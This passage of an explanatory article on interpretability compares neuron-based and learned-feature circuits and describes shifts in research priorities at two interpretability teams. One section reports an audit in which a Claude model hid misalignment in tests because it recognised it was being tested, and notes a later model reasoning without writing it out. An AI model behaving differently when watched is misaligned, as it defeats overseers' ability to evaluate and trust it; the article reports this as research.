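*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, retested this objection by looking at what neurons write as well as when they activate. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to two subjects that seem unrelated, a password-cracking tool and the Bible, but in both cases it promotes "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the samples studied, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

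Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so facts seem to be distributed across them. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A circuit of neurons would therefore be readable but long, and learned features could shorten it.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which uses average gradients to translate a direction inside the model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy gradients at some token positions corrupt this average, and built an improved lens. Repeating the 1 per cent estimate with the improved lens would be a useful check.

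Neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Two teams change their priorities

Two major interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team would focus on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks. One of their examples is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in tests, partly because it could tell that it was being tested. Without needing a circuit, the researchers subtracted a single direction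 for this awareness and found a misalignment rate of about 8 per cent.

Some of the team's reasons concern SAEs directly. They spent much of 2024 trying to improve reconstruction and sparsity, and learned little about whether the features were useful. They expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models also went poorly. These disappointments concern using learned features to detect and edit concepts, and don't test whether a feature circuit correctly explains a computation.

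Nanda and colleagues don't want everyone to stop ambitious reverse-engineering. But one commenter objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from the curiosity that leads to major discoveries.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly because of urgent problems with current models. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading its output. People investigating real misbehaviour also need to know what a model was "thinking".

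Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which is relevant to circuits. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But neither announcement compares features with neurons, and a complete account in terms of neurons could be just as difficult. Anthropic's researchers haven't given up on SAEs either, and in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called them a valuable tool.

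### When to use each

Neurons are the better starting point for a model that has no good dictionary, and for following a model through training, where each checkpoint might need a new dictionary. They suit behaviours that depend mainly on MLPs, such as recalling a fact. Intervening on neurons also avoids having to handle error terms.

Learned features are more useful where the model has no natural units. No nonlinearity acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream, or of the queries and keys in attention, so explaining why a head attended to "Sally" calls for features. Transcoders are also worth trying when many neurons each contribute a little to the same concept and a person has to read the result.

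If a public dictionary exists, a researcher can build both a feature circuit and a neuron circuit, since scoring the neurons with RelP takes little compute. The feature circuit should be clearly smaller at the same faithfulness, even without its error nodes, or should lead to better predictions about interventions. Both circuits need the same selection rule, unlike those in Li and Subramani's size comparison.
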